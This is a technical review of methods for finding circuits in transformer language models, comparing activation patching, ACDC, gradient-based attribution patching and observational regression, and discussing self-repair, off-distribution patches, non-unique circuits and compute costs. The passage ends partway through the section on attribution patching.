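# Finding circuits in language models by intervention or by observation: what each costs and what each can recover

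## What a circuit is, and two ways to look for one

A circuit is a small set of a neural network's internal parts, together with the links between them, that produces one behaviour, such as matching a verb to its subject or giving the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. Finding circuits is one of the main activities of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a model does by the computations inside it.

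Researchers look for circuits in two broad ways. They can change something inside the network and measure the effect on the output, or they can record its internal activity on many inputs without intervening and search the recordings for statistical dependencies. Most existing methods take the first approach, and they require a lot of computation when the network has hundreds of thousands of parts. Whether the second approach can replace the first depends largely on how one defines dependence between parts of a network.

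### The transformer as a graph

Nearly all of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer cuts its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred to tens of thousands of numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the stream as a running sum: each layer computes something from the current value and adds the result back in. For layer $i$,

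$$r_i = r_{i-1} + \text{attn}_i + \text{mlp}_i .$$

The attention term comes from several attention heads, which work in parallel. Each head takes information from the stream at some token positions and adds it at another. In a transformer, this is the only way one word can affect the processing of another. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) term comes from a block that handles each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each, and uses a second matrix to shrink the list back to the stream's width. The entries of the longer list are the neurons. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. An activation is the number or vector that one of these parts computes on a given input.

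Each layer uses the results of the layers before it, so the computation runs in a fixed order without loops and can be drawn as a directed graph. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, did this for Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind. They treated each attention head and each MLP block, at each token position, as a separate node. Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with 64 heads and one MLP block, which makes 5,200 nodes per position. The residual stream carries each head's output to every later layer, so each head has a link to everything downstream of it. A graph this densely connected explains very little. A circuit is a sparse subgraph that keeps only the few nodes and links that matter for a particular behaviour.

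### Neurons, features and the number of nodes

A circuit's nodes can be attention heads, whole MLP blocks or individual neurons. Attention heads and MLP blocks are few, but each does many jobs. Neurons are finer, but many of them respond to things that seem unrelated. The best-known example, from an image model, fired both for cat faces and for the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts have to share neurons. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still class this as a hypothesis, partly because neurons can come to mix concepts even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

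Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to undo the mixing. An SAE is a small additional network that learns to rewrite an activation vector $x$ as a sum

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \varepsilon(x),$$

where the $v_i$ are fixed directions from a large dictionary, $b$ is a constant, and only a few of the coefficients $f_i(x)$ differ from zero on any one input. Each coefficient is an SAE feature, and ideally it responds to one recognisable concept. The last term is whatever the dictionary fails to capture. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained SAEs with 64 times as many features as the model's width and found that the leftover accounted for 1–15% of the variance. In return they got smaller circuits. On subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a small open model, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons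 to account for half. (This varied with the sentence type. An 86-node circuit for agreement across a relative clause, as in "The athlete that the managers like", kept only 21% of the performance.)

Searching for circuits among SAE features instead of attention heads means searching a much larger graph. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) worked with 32,768 SAE features at each of the model's 12 layers, or 393,216 in all. That gives about 1.07 billion possible links between each pair of adjacent layers.

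It is no longer obvious that finding compact circuits requires SAE features rather than neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, point out that earlier comparisons measured "neurons" after the MLP block's final multiplication, where individual coordinates have no special status. Measuring them before that multiplication made the circuits about a hundred times smaller. With a better method of scoring neurons as well, around 200 of them reproduced Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour on the agreement task almost perfectly, about as compactly as SAE features did. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field misread its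 original evidence for superposition. The Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports his estimate that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning. In the same article, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objects that understanding part of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture.

This argument matters less than one might expect for how much work it takes to find circuits. Even GPT-2 XL, an old and small model, has 307,200 neurons, so the graph is very large with either choice of node.

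### Interventions

An intervention sets an activation to a value it would not have taken on the given input, and the rest of the network then runs as usual. The standard notation, from causal inference, is $\text{do}(a = a')$, which means that $a$ is set to $a'$ regardless of what the earlier layers computed.

The replacement value can be zero, or the activation's average over many inputs, but often it comes from a second prompt. Marks and colleagues give the example of "The teacher" and "The teachers". The first is the clean prompt. The second is the corrupted prompt, which here only means a minimal variation that changes the right answer. As a measure of behaviour take $m = \log P(\text{"are"}) - \log P(\text{"is"})$, the model's preference for the plural verb. Activation patching runs the model on the clean prompt, swaps in one component's activation from the corrupted prompt, and computes

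$$m(\text{clean} \mid \text{do}(a = a_{\text{corrupted}})) - m(\text{clean}).$$

If the difference is large, the component carries information about number that the model uses to choose the verb. One can also put a clean activation into a corrupted run. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) uses the common names "noising" for putting a corrupted activation into a clean run and "denoising" for the reverse.

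Suppose a component B feeds a later component A both directly and through a third component, C. The total effect of B on A is the change in A when we alter B and let everything after it respond, including C. The direct effect is the change in A when only the value passing directly from B to A changes and C stays as it was. In a transformer, the direct effect is easy to isolate because A's input is a sum, so we can subtract B's old contribution, add the new one, and leave the other terms alone. The formula above measures a component's total effect on the output, but many papers call this an indirect effect because, in their framing, the cause is the change of prompt and the component is an intermediate step.

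A component's total and direct effects can differ in practice. Lieberum and colleagues took the 45 components of Chinchilla with the largest direct effects on the answer's logit and patched each one to measure its total effect. The two with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and the researchers could not fully explain why. Head 18 of layer 24 had a far larger total effect than its direct effect suggested, because it mainly supplied later heads with the position of the correct answer.

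### Observational data

Observational data are activations and outputs recorded without altering anything inside the network. The prompts can vary, so data from a thousand different sentences, or from a thousand pairs of clean and corrupted prompts run without patching, are still observational.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, illustrate the difference with a model that refuses some requests. Let $h$ be the activations at some layer and $y$ the event of a refusal. Recordings can show that $p(y \mid h)$ differs from $p(y)$, which means the activations help predict whether the model will refuse. Recordings alone do not determine $p(y \mid \text{do}(h = h'))$, the probability of a refusal after someone overwrites the activations with $h'$. An earlier layer might represent something else that affects both $h$ and the refusal,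 in which case $h$ could predict refusals without causing them.

Anyone who has a language model's weights can intervene anywhere in it, so the main argument for observing instead is that it takes less compute. In medicine or economics, by contrast, people rely on observational data because the experiment is impossible or unethical.

### Four things that "A depends on B" can mean

At least four different claims go by this wording.

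- Wiring: A takes B's output as one of its inputs.
- Prediction: knowing B helps to predict A once one holds the other recorded components fixed.
- Effect: setting B to a new value changes A by some definite amount.
- Role in a behaviour: B matters to one particular output, and it matters by way of A.

A small example separates them. Let the network compute B, then C, then A, each a single number, and let $u$ and $v$ be two properties of the prompt that vary independently of each other. Suppose

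$$B = u, \qquad C = B + v, \qquad A = 2C - B,$$

and suppose that the model's preference for the plural verb is $m = 3C$, so that A plays no part in choosing the verb and serves some other purpose.

B is wired to A, since it appears in the formula for A. For prediction, if we record all three numbers over many prompts and fit A as a weighted sum of B and C, the fit is exact and the weight on B is −1. For the effect, if we raise B by 1 and let the rest run, C goes up by 1 and A goes up by 2 − 1 = 1. So B has a negative weight in the prediction but a positive total effect on A. As for B's role in choosing the verb, raising B by 1 raises $m$ by 3, all of it through C and none through A.

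The regression's weight of −1 is the direct effect of B on A. Observation recovered it because the toy network is linear and the recording included everything relevant. If we leave C out of the recording, the weight on B becomes +1. If we keep C but use only prompts with $v = 0$, then C equals B on every run, and the weights (−1, 2), (1, 0) and (0, 1) on B and C all fit equally well. The wiring hasn't changed, and an intervention would still find a direct effect of −1 and a total effect of +1. What predicts A therefore depends on the prompts and on what we record, as well as on the network.

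Total effects can also mislead. If the network had computed $A = C - B$, the two routes from B to A would cancel exactly, and changing B would have no effect on A.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, show a similar split in a real model, with the output in place of A. Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Guo and colleagues ranked SAE features by a statistical importance score that uses only recorded activations and outputs, then set individual features to zero. Removing the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability, while removing the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403. They picked this example after the main analysis, so it shows that the split can happen but not how often.

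### Three positions

In a transformer, wiring alone cannot single out a circuit, since nearly every component has some path to every later one. Existing methods look for circuits in the other three senses, but they differ in which sense they use. Activation patching usually measures a component's effect on a chosen output, so it bears on the component's role in a behaviour. Yin and colleagues look for the dependency skeleton, the list of which components influence which others, and say they are not trying to measure the causal effect of each link. They find the skeleton by regression, which measures how well some components predict others. Joshi and colleagues complain that "circuit" can refer to different target quantities in different papers, which makes results hard to compare. About half of the dispute over methods is about which quantity to look for, and the other half is about whether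 the methods that need less computation find what they are looking for.

There are three main approaches. The first is to intervene on components. Its proponents argue that only changing a component shows what the rest of the network does with it. The second is to approximate interventions with gradients, as in attribution patching, which estimates the effects of many patches at once from a few runs of the model. The third is to record activations on ordinary runs and use regression to fit each later component as a weighted sum of a few earlier ones. Yin and colleagues do this with the Lasso, a form of sparse regression.

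## The case for intervening, and where interventions mislead

The case for intervening starts with how convenient neural networks are to study causally. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Hydra Effect* that the difficulties are almost the opposite of the usual ones. Researchers know the exact causal graph, because it is the network's own computation, and they can rerun the same case with any edit. The difficulty is that the network has so many parts, all unlabeled. On this view, there is little reason to infer an effect from correlations when researchers can measure it directly.

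### Pearl's three rungs

The theory behind this comes from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of modern causal inference. He arranges questions about causes on a ladder with three rungs. The first rung is association, which covers whether A and B go together in recorded data. The second is intervention, which covers whether changing A changes B. The third is the counterfactual, which covers whether changing A would have changed B in a particular case that has already happened. Evidence from one rung isn't enough to answer a question on a higher one, because several different causal structures can produce the same lower-rung evidence.

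Joshi and colleagues apply the ladder to their refusal example. On the first rung, an accurate probe (a small classifier trained on a layer's activations) shows only that refusal can be decoded from that layer. If overwriting the activations changes how often the model refuses, this shows that editing the layer changes refusals on the prompts tested, but not that the layer is the refusal mechanism or that the edit will work against new jailbreaks. The counterfactual question is what change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt on which a jailbreak succeeded, and the answer applies only to that run.

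Joshi and colleagues also compared wording with evidence for 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers. Roughly half could bear a stronger reading than the method supported, often because of words like "encodes" or "the circuit". (This depends on how one reads common verbs, so it's a count of possible overstatements.)

Counterfactuals may be easier to reach in a network than the ladder suggests. A forward pass can be deterministic, so one can rerun the jailbroken prompt with one activation changed and see what would have happened. However, Joshi and colleagues list it as an open question when activation patching amounts to a true counterfactual. The problem is harder for claims about a concept such as honesty than for claims about a particular vector, because someone has to specify what stays fixed while the concept changes.

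### Information that is present but unused

A network can hold information that it doesn't use, partly because activations reflect everything about the prompt that earlier layers passed along. A probe can pick up any of it. Elazar and colleagues addressed this in 2021 with amnesic probing, which removes a property from the activations and checks whether the model's behaviour changes.

Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) provide a recent example in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*. They studied latent reasoning models, which don't write out their reasoning in words. After reading the question, such a model feeds its last hidden vector, called a "latent thought", back in as the next input. The models in this study did this for six steps before answering. Earlier researchers had decoded what looked like a breadth-first search from the thoughts of one such model, Coconut, on a task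 that involves following links in a graph. Early thoughts spread probability over several candidate nodes, and later ones concentrated it on nodes leading to the target.

Aswal and colleagues trained a control from the same base, GPT-2 small, on the same curriculum. It had fixed, learned tokens where Coconut has fed-back vectors, so it couldn't carry a search forward in the proposed way. The same pattern appeared in the control. They then removed the thoughts at test time and measured accuracy (in per cent):

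| Model | Graph task, intact | Graph task, thoughts removed | Arithmetic, intact | Arithmetic, thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Coconut, altered curriculum | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| CODI, another latent reasoning model | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Control with fixed tokens | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |

Coconut's thoughts contained a readable search on the graph task, but the model didn't need it, whereas it depended heavily on its thoughts for arithmetic. Decoding the thoughts alone would not have revealed this difference.

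But Coconut's thoughts did have some influence on its answers in the graph task, even though it answered just as well without them. When Aswal and colleagues amplified the directions in the thoughts to which the model's loss was most sensitive, its answers flipped significantly more often than when they amplified random directions. The model may have had another way of solving the task, which it used once the thoughts were removed. If so, a removal experiment can understate what a part does in the intact network.

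### Compensation by later layers

McGrath and colleagues had found this kind of compensation, now usually called self-repair, in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla. They ran 1,209 factual prompts and ablated one layer at a time, replacing the layer's output with its output on other prompts to remove its contribution. After they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer than before. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the model's favoured answer, lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The total effect of such an ablation therefore greatly understates the layer's importance in an ordinary run.

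Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect by ablating single heads on ordinary training text. They measured repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's own direct effect. If ablating a head removes a direct contribution of 0.5 but the logit drops by only 0.2, later parts of the model have repaired 0.3. They found repair in several model families, but it was incomplete and varied so much from token to token that they doubted it had a single mechanism. Possibly 30% of it came from the normalisation step before the output, which divides the residual stream vector by a number proportional to its length. Ablating a head usually shortens the vector, so it is divided by a smaller number and everything left in it has a larger effect on the logits.

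The best-documented backups belong to a circuit that Kevin Wang and colleagues described in GPT-2 small in 2023. In the task, called indirect object identification (IOI), the model should continue "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads, the name movers, help write the correct name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating all three changes the logit margin between the two names, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads make up for the loss. Ablating the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

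Gong and colleagues find backup heads by intervening twice. They measure how much ablating a head changes the output, first in the intact model and then with the name movers removed, and rank heads by the increase. This ranking identified the eight backups with an area under the ROC curve of 0.941, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.665 for the best attribution score from the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the area fell to about 0.40, so one has to know the main circuit before looking for its backups.

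They also prove that a completely dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have identical activations, identical gradients and identical effects when ablated alone. In such a case, recordings of ordinary runs wouldn't distinguish them either, because their activations match.

It's possible that few backups are dormant in this sense. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that what looks like a component switching on is a fixed coupling that was already at work. They had four models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, judge statements as true or false. In each they found one or two neurons responsible for just over half of the verdict. Instead of deleting this core signal, they varied its strength $\lambda$. At 1 the core has its natural value, at −1 it has the value from a matching statement of the opposite truth, and at 0 it is halfway between. The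 contribution of a later unit $r$ to the verdict then followed a straight line,

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda .$$

A negative $\gamma_r$ means that the unit opposes the core signal. As the signal weakens, this opposition also weakens, so the unit appears to compensate for the loss. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the results at two others, with an $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same rule, all with negative slopes.

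Ahmad and colleagues chose their units because they write words related to truth and falsehood, so the proportions may not carry over to other units. Still, their evidence is better than that of earlier work, because a single ablation gives only one data point, which can't show whether self-repair switches on abruptly or changes gradually with the size of the intervention. If they are right, graded interventions are the way to measure self-repair, and recordings of ordinary runs might also contain traces of it. Either way, the remedies for self-repair require more runs of the model, and patching already takes a lot of compute because of the runs it needs.

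### Activations the network never produces

Ahmad and colleagues claim a straight line only for strengths between −1 and 1, where the core's value lies between two values that the network produces by itself. Many interventions go well beyond that range. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) mentions patching experiments that multiply feature values by up to 15.

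Even a small patch can push activations outside their natural range. Suppose the activations for some class of inputs fill a disc of radius $r$ centred at the origin. Patching the first coordinate of the activation $(r, 0)$ into the activation $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre and so outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that some patch of this kind leaves the natural region for any shape except a box aligned with the coordinate axes. They also measured the shift caused by three common methods in real models, including replacing activations with their SAE reconstructions, and found that all three produced activations that differed from natural ones.

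The shift doesn't affect the result if the next layer's weights ignore its direction. It is harmful when it opens a path that is inactive in ordinary use. Grant and colleagues built a small network that labels an input as class A when its score is above zero. Natural class A inputs raise the score through one of two hidden units. Adding the average difference between the classes to a class B input also raises its score, to 0.5, but entirely through a third unit that no natural input of either class activates. The higher score could therefore be mistaken for proof that the difference vector works as supposed. When they moved the patched activation back among mixtures of natural class A activations, the effect disappeared.

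They propose a partial remedy for methods that learn which directions to patch: adding a training penalty for distance from natural activations. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced the shift without lowering accuracy. They say a smaller shift lowers the risk of opening a hidden path without ruling it out. Replacing a component's whole output with its output on another real prompt avoids part of the problem, because the network does produce that vector, but it may never produce it together with the other activations in the run.

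### Dependence on the corrupted prompt

The choice of corrupted prompt also affects the result. For example, GPT-2 small should complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. In the original study of this task, Hanna and colleagues (2023) used a corrupted prompt in which the starting year ends in 01. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, found that all the heads important for the original prompt were also important for the corrupted one. This makes sense, because after "01" the model still has to avoid "00". The heads that handle the comparison became less important when the starting year ended in 00. Ferrando and Voita conclude that patching is fragile because its results depend on the template the researcher chooses.

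They measured importance by tracing contributions through ordinary runs and didn't repeat the patching with both templates. Their result therefore shows how much the two prompts have in common with the original, but not how much a patched circuit would change. An interventionist can also reply that the contrast is part of the question, since patching finds what carries the difference between two prompts, and that difference depends on the pair chosen. This is a fair answer if researchers name the contrast whenever they report the circuit, but a weak defence of calling the result "the greater-than circuit".

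### Different circuits that pass the same tests

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether differences between circuits found on different inputs mean anything. They used a simple copying task in which the model should produce D after a sequence like A B C D … A B C, and varied only how common the words were in the training data. They drew three samples for each of four frequency bands and a mixed control, then extracted a circuit from each sample in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, for a total of 75 circuits. The extraction method was ACDC, which starts from the whole graph and deletes each link whose patching changes the output by less than a set threshold.

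The circuits did look specialised when compared by their links. In every model, circuits from the same band overlapped more than circuits from different bands, though the gap was small. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared 38.5% of all the links found in either, compared with 36.6% for circuits from different bands. In the smallest model, the figures were 79.5% and 76.3%.

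The behaviour showed no such specialisation. When Makou and colleagues added the links found for only one band to the core shared by all five conditions, accuracy on other bands rose by 81% to 97% as much as on the links' own band. The links found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap between the shared core and the full circuit in every model except the smallest, where low accuracy on the task made the estimate unstable. Repeated extractions within a band gave similar results. In the largest model, only 21–27% of links appeared in all three extractions, yet a circuit from one sample was about as accurate on another sample's test data as on its own. A smaller replication on subject-verb agreement supported these results. The tests did detect specialisation in small transformers that used different components for two different rules in a synthetic task.

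Some results also depended on how the researchers ran the intervention. The slight advantage that links had on their own band vanished when Makou and colleagues set the removed activations to zero instead of taking them from a corrupted prompt, although zeroing also left the larger models close to chance. The choice of which links to keep during scoring mattered even more. Keeping every outgoing link of any component with at least one selected link, rather than only the selected links, raised the accuracy of the shared core by 22 to 85 percentage points, depending on the model. A circuit's high accuracy score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which links the test left intact.

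Makou and colleagues interpret their results to mean that ACDC samples from a family of interchangeable circuits that all carry out the same mechanism. This is the mild form of non-uniqueness, and they advise running the extraction several times and keeping the links that appear in most runs.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found a more troubling problem, which is that many different explanations of one network can pass the same test. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to check every candidate explanation, and they found 85 different subnetworks that computed XOR perfectly. They also tested two algorithms for XOR by intervention. One combines "A or B" with "not both", and the other combines "A but not B" with "B but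 not A". They counted a match between an algorithm's variables and a set of neurons as perfect if swapping values in the network always had the effect that the algorithm predicted. The two algorithms had 159 perfect matches in total, with at least one each.

So even exhaustive interventions didn't determine which algorithm the network was running. Computing XOR with a handful of neurons is much simpler than modelling language, and larger networks may leave either less room for rival accounts or more. Méloux and colleagues suggest either giving up on a single correct explanation and asking only that an explanation predict or control behaviour, or requiring it to pass several kinds of test together. The looser standard is reasonable for someone who wants to change what a model does, but less satisfying for someone who wants to know whether the model will behave the same way on untested inputs.

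### Stating the assumptions

Researchers can measure the effect of one edit on one prompt without assumptions, by running the edited network, but they need assumptions to conclude from a collection of such effects that certain parts of the network are the circuit. Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that papers should state these identification assumptions, by which they mean the conditions that must hold for the causal claim to follow from the data.

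Lin and Liu, whose slogan is "Validation is not identification," list three conditions for activation patching. The chosen components must account for all the causal pathways, patching must not activate dormant parallel ones, and the score must reflect the behaviour of interest. The backup heads in GPT-2 small show how the first condition can fail, and the third unit in Grant and colleagues' toy network shows how the second can. The measured effect doesn't reveal either failure. Interventional work therefore has to justify its assumptions as much as observational work does, because a large patching effect is real but doesn't show which route produced it.

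They want the abstract to state whether a claim is causal and, if so, which strategy identifies it. A numbered section should list the assumptions and the reasons for believing them. For each core assumption, the paper should report a test, show how the conclusions change if the assumption fails, or name a finding that would count against it. It should also discuss what would be left of the conclusions without that assumption.

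Lin and Liu's argument is stronger than their evidence that papers neglect identification assumptions. None of the ten papers they examined had a dedicated section on these assumptions, and eight at least partly offered a validation score instead, but Lin and Liu picked the ten by hand. A wider audit of 30 papers also found no such section, but its coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as title and venue, where a section from the main text would be unlikely to show up. Lin and Liu also consider the objection that interpretability is engineering and needs no theory of causes. They reply that researchers who hold this view can describe their results without causal language, and the requirement then doesn't apply to them.

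## What interventions cost, and how gradients reduce the cost

Activation patching requires a separate run of the model for every component on every prompt. This takes little compute for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small but is impractical for the neurons of a large model, so researchers mostly estimate the effects of those patches from gradients.

### Counting the runs

Suppose a researcher has $n$ pairs of clean and corrupted prompts and wants to measure the effect of each of $k$ components. Two ordinary runs per pair supply all the activations. Each component then needs its own patched run for each pair, because patching two together would measure only their joint effect. The total is $n(k+2)$ runs, or $O(nk)$, so the number of runs grows roughly in proportion to both $n$ and $k$. Restarting each run from the patched layer saves roughly half the computation, since nothing before that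 layer changes, but the computation still grows as $O(nk)$.

Intervening on each attention head of GPT-2 small takes 14,600 runs for 100 pairs of prompts. Treating each head at each position of a 20-token prompt as a separate component raises this to about 288,000. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron nodes in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla on a 1,024-token prompt, or about 2.6 million at each position. By the usual rules of thumb, running the model once for each of these nodes on a single pair of prompts would take about two-thirds of the computation used to train it.

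With SAE features, even a small model takes a long time to test exhaustively. The 393,216 features of GPT-2 small have about $1.2 \times 10^{10}$ possible links across its 11 pairs of adjacent layers. At an assumed 1,000 patched runs per second, testing every node on one pair of prompts would take under seven minutes, and testing every link would take about 137 days. For 100 pairs of prompts, the nodes would take 11 hours and the links 37 years.

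These are upper limits, because most SAE features are zero on any given input, and patching a feature that is zero on both prompts does nothing. If 50 features per layer are active at some token position, only 600 of the 393,216 need testing there. But different prompts activate different features, so a search over varied text still has to test many of the 393,216.

The number of links grows quickly even when the components are whole heads and MLP blocks. Each head is usually counted as having three inputs. The query and key together determine which positions the head attends to, and the value determines what it copies from them. Every earlier component can feed into each of these inputs. The link counts below are from *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026).

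| Model | Attention heads | Links |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 32,491 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 512 | 386,713 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1,024 | 1,592,881 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,200 | 2,235,025 |

GPT-2 XL has about 8 times as many heads as GPT-2 small and 69 times as many links. The number of parameters matters less than the number of heads. Gemma-2-2B is larger than the 1-billion-parameter Llama but has fewer heads. Sun (2025) reports just over 79,000 links for Gemma-2-2B in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*.

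### Searching link by link

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) is the standard automated search by patching. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, designed it to copy what researchers had been doing by hand. It needs a set of clean prompts, a corrupted version of each, and a threshold $\tau$. The search then goes as follows:

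1. Start with the full graph $G$ as the current circuit $H$, and order the components from the output back to the input.
2. Take the next component in that order and pick one of the links into it. Tentatively cut the link by giving the receiving component the sender's activation from the corrupted prompt.
3. Compare the model's predictions with and without the cut. If $D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H_{\text{new}}) - D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$, delete the link for good. Otherwise restore it. Here $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another.
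4. Repeat for the component's other incoming links, then move on to the next component.

Each test runs on the graph left by earlier deletions. The tests therefore can't all run at the same time, and the result can depend on their order, as it did in one of Conmy and colleagues' experiments. Small losses can also add up, because the threshold limits the damage from each deletion, not the total.

ACDC did well on the greater-than task in GPT-2 small. It kept 68 of about 32,000 links, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. It was less reliable elsewhere. On two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, it did poorly when Conmy and colleagues replaced activations with corrupted ones, but it recovered the circuit perfectly at any threshold when they used zeros instead.

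ACDC is also slow. Wu and Barez timed it on single IOI prompts in GPT-2 Large, where it took about 18,000 seconds (five hours) per prompt on an A100, a data-centre GPU. Two gradient methods took less than 10 seconds. GPT-2 Large has about 811,000 links by the count used above, so ACDC took about 22 milliseconds per link. That isn't slow for a step that requires two forward passes, so the long run time comes from the number of links.

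One way to reduce the computation is to discard some attention heads before patching. *APP* (Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) first uses two quickly computed scores to discard heads that look unimportant. One is a standard pruning score, and the other multiplies the size of a head's weights by the difference between its clean and corrupted activations. *APP* then applies path patching to the remaining heads, tracing effects back from the output head by head. Across five tasks and four models, this removed 56% of the heads on average and cut the computation by 60% to 93%.

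But the shortened search found only 52% to 78% of the heads that the full search found, depending on the task. For IOI in GPT-2 Large, the full search returned 193 heads that restored 93% of the model's performance, while the shortened search returned 92 of those heads, which restored 68%. Andersen and colleagues point out that a pruning score based only on weights and activations can rate a head highly when it isn't critical to the task. It can also discard a critical head, which is then never tested by patching.

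### Finding the smallest circuit

The computation described so far measures the effects of components or links more or less one at a time. Finding the smallest set of components that reproduces a behaviour is a different problem, because the effects of single components don't simply add up. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small have about $2 \times 10^{43}$ subsets, which is far too many to test.

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) prove that algorithms that avoid testing them all are unlikely to work in general. They study multilayer perceptrons, which are whole networks built like a transformer's MLP blocks, and treat neurons as the components. In one version of the problem, the algorithm is given a network, one example $x$ and a number $u$. It must find at most $u$ neurons that give the same output on $x$ as the full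 network when the other neurons are removed.

This problem is NP-complete. If an algorithm could always solve it in polynomial time (a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size), the same would be true of thousands of other problems for which nobody has found such an algorithm. Adolfi and colleagues prove several related results:

- Requiring the circuit to match the network on every possible input puts the problem in a class that complexity theorists believe is harder still.
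- The patching version is also NP-complete. Here the task is to find a few neurons whose activations, copied from a run on one input into runs on several others, always produce the first input's output.
- Limiting the search to shallow networks or small circuits doesn't make these problems tractable.
- Under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or within any chosen percentage of it.

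Quasi-minimal circuits are a more modest goal and are easy to find. Adolfi and colleagues call a circuit quasi-minimal if it reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one neuron known to be indispensable to it. An algorithm can find one by removing neurons from the full network one at a time until the output changes. The last neuron removed is indispensable, and together with the neurons that remain it forms a quasi-minimal circuit, though any number of the others may be useless. Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which would explain why its results can look good and still contain superfluous parts.

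Choosing different data doesn't remove this hardness. In these proofs, the researcher already has the entire network, including its weights, and can run it on any input. The difficulty comes from searching the subsets, so a fast method that works from recorded activations can't guarantee finding the smallest circuit either. These results concern the worst case, and trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this. Most practical methods avoid the problem by scoring single components or links instead, and the rest of this section is about reducing the computation those scores require.

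### Attribution patching

Neel Nanda proposed attribution patching in 2022 as a fast approximation to activation patching. Fix a clean prompt, and let $m(a)$ be the measure of behaviour as a function of one component's activation $a$, with everything after that component responding as usual. The true effect of the patch is $m(a_{\text{corr}}) - m(a_{\text{clean}})$. A first-order Taylor expansion around the clean activation gives

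$$m(a_{\text{corr}}) \approx m(a_{\text{clean}}) + (a_{\text{corr}} - a_{\text{clean}})^\top \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{a_{\text{clean}}},$$

so the estimated effect is

$$\hat I(a) = (a_{\text{corr}} - a_{\text{clean}})^\top \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{a_{\text{clean}}} .$$

The method measures how quickly the behaviour changes as the activation moves away from its clean value, and assumes that this rate stays the same all the way to the corrupted value.

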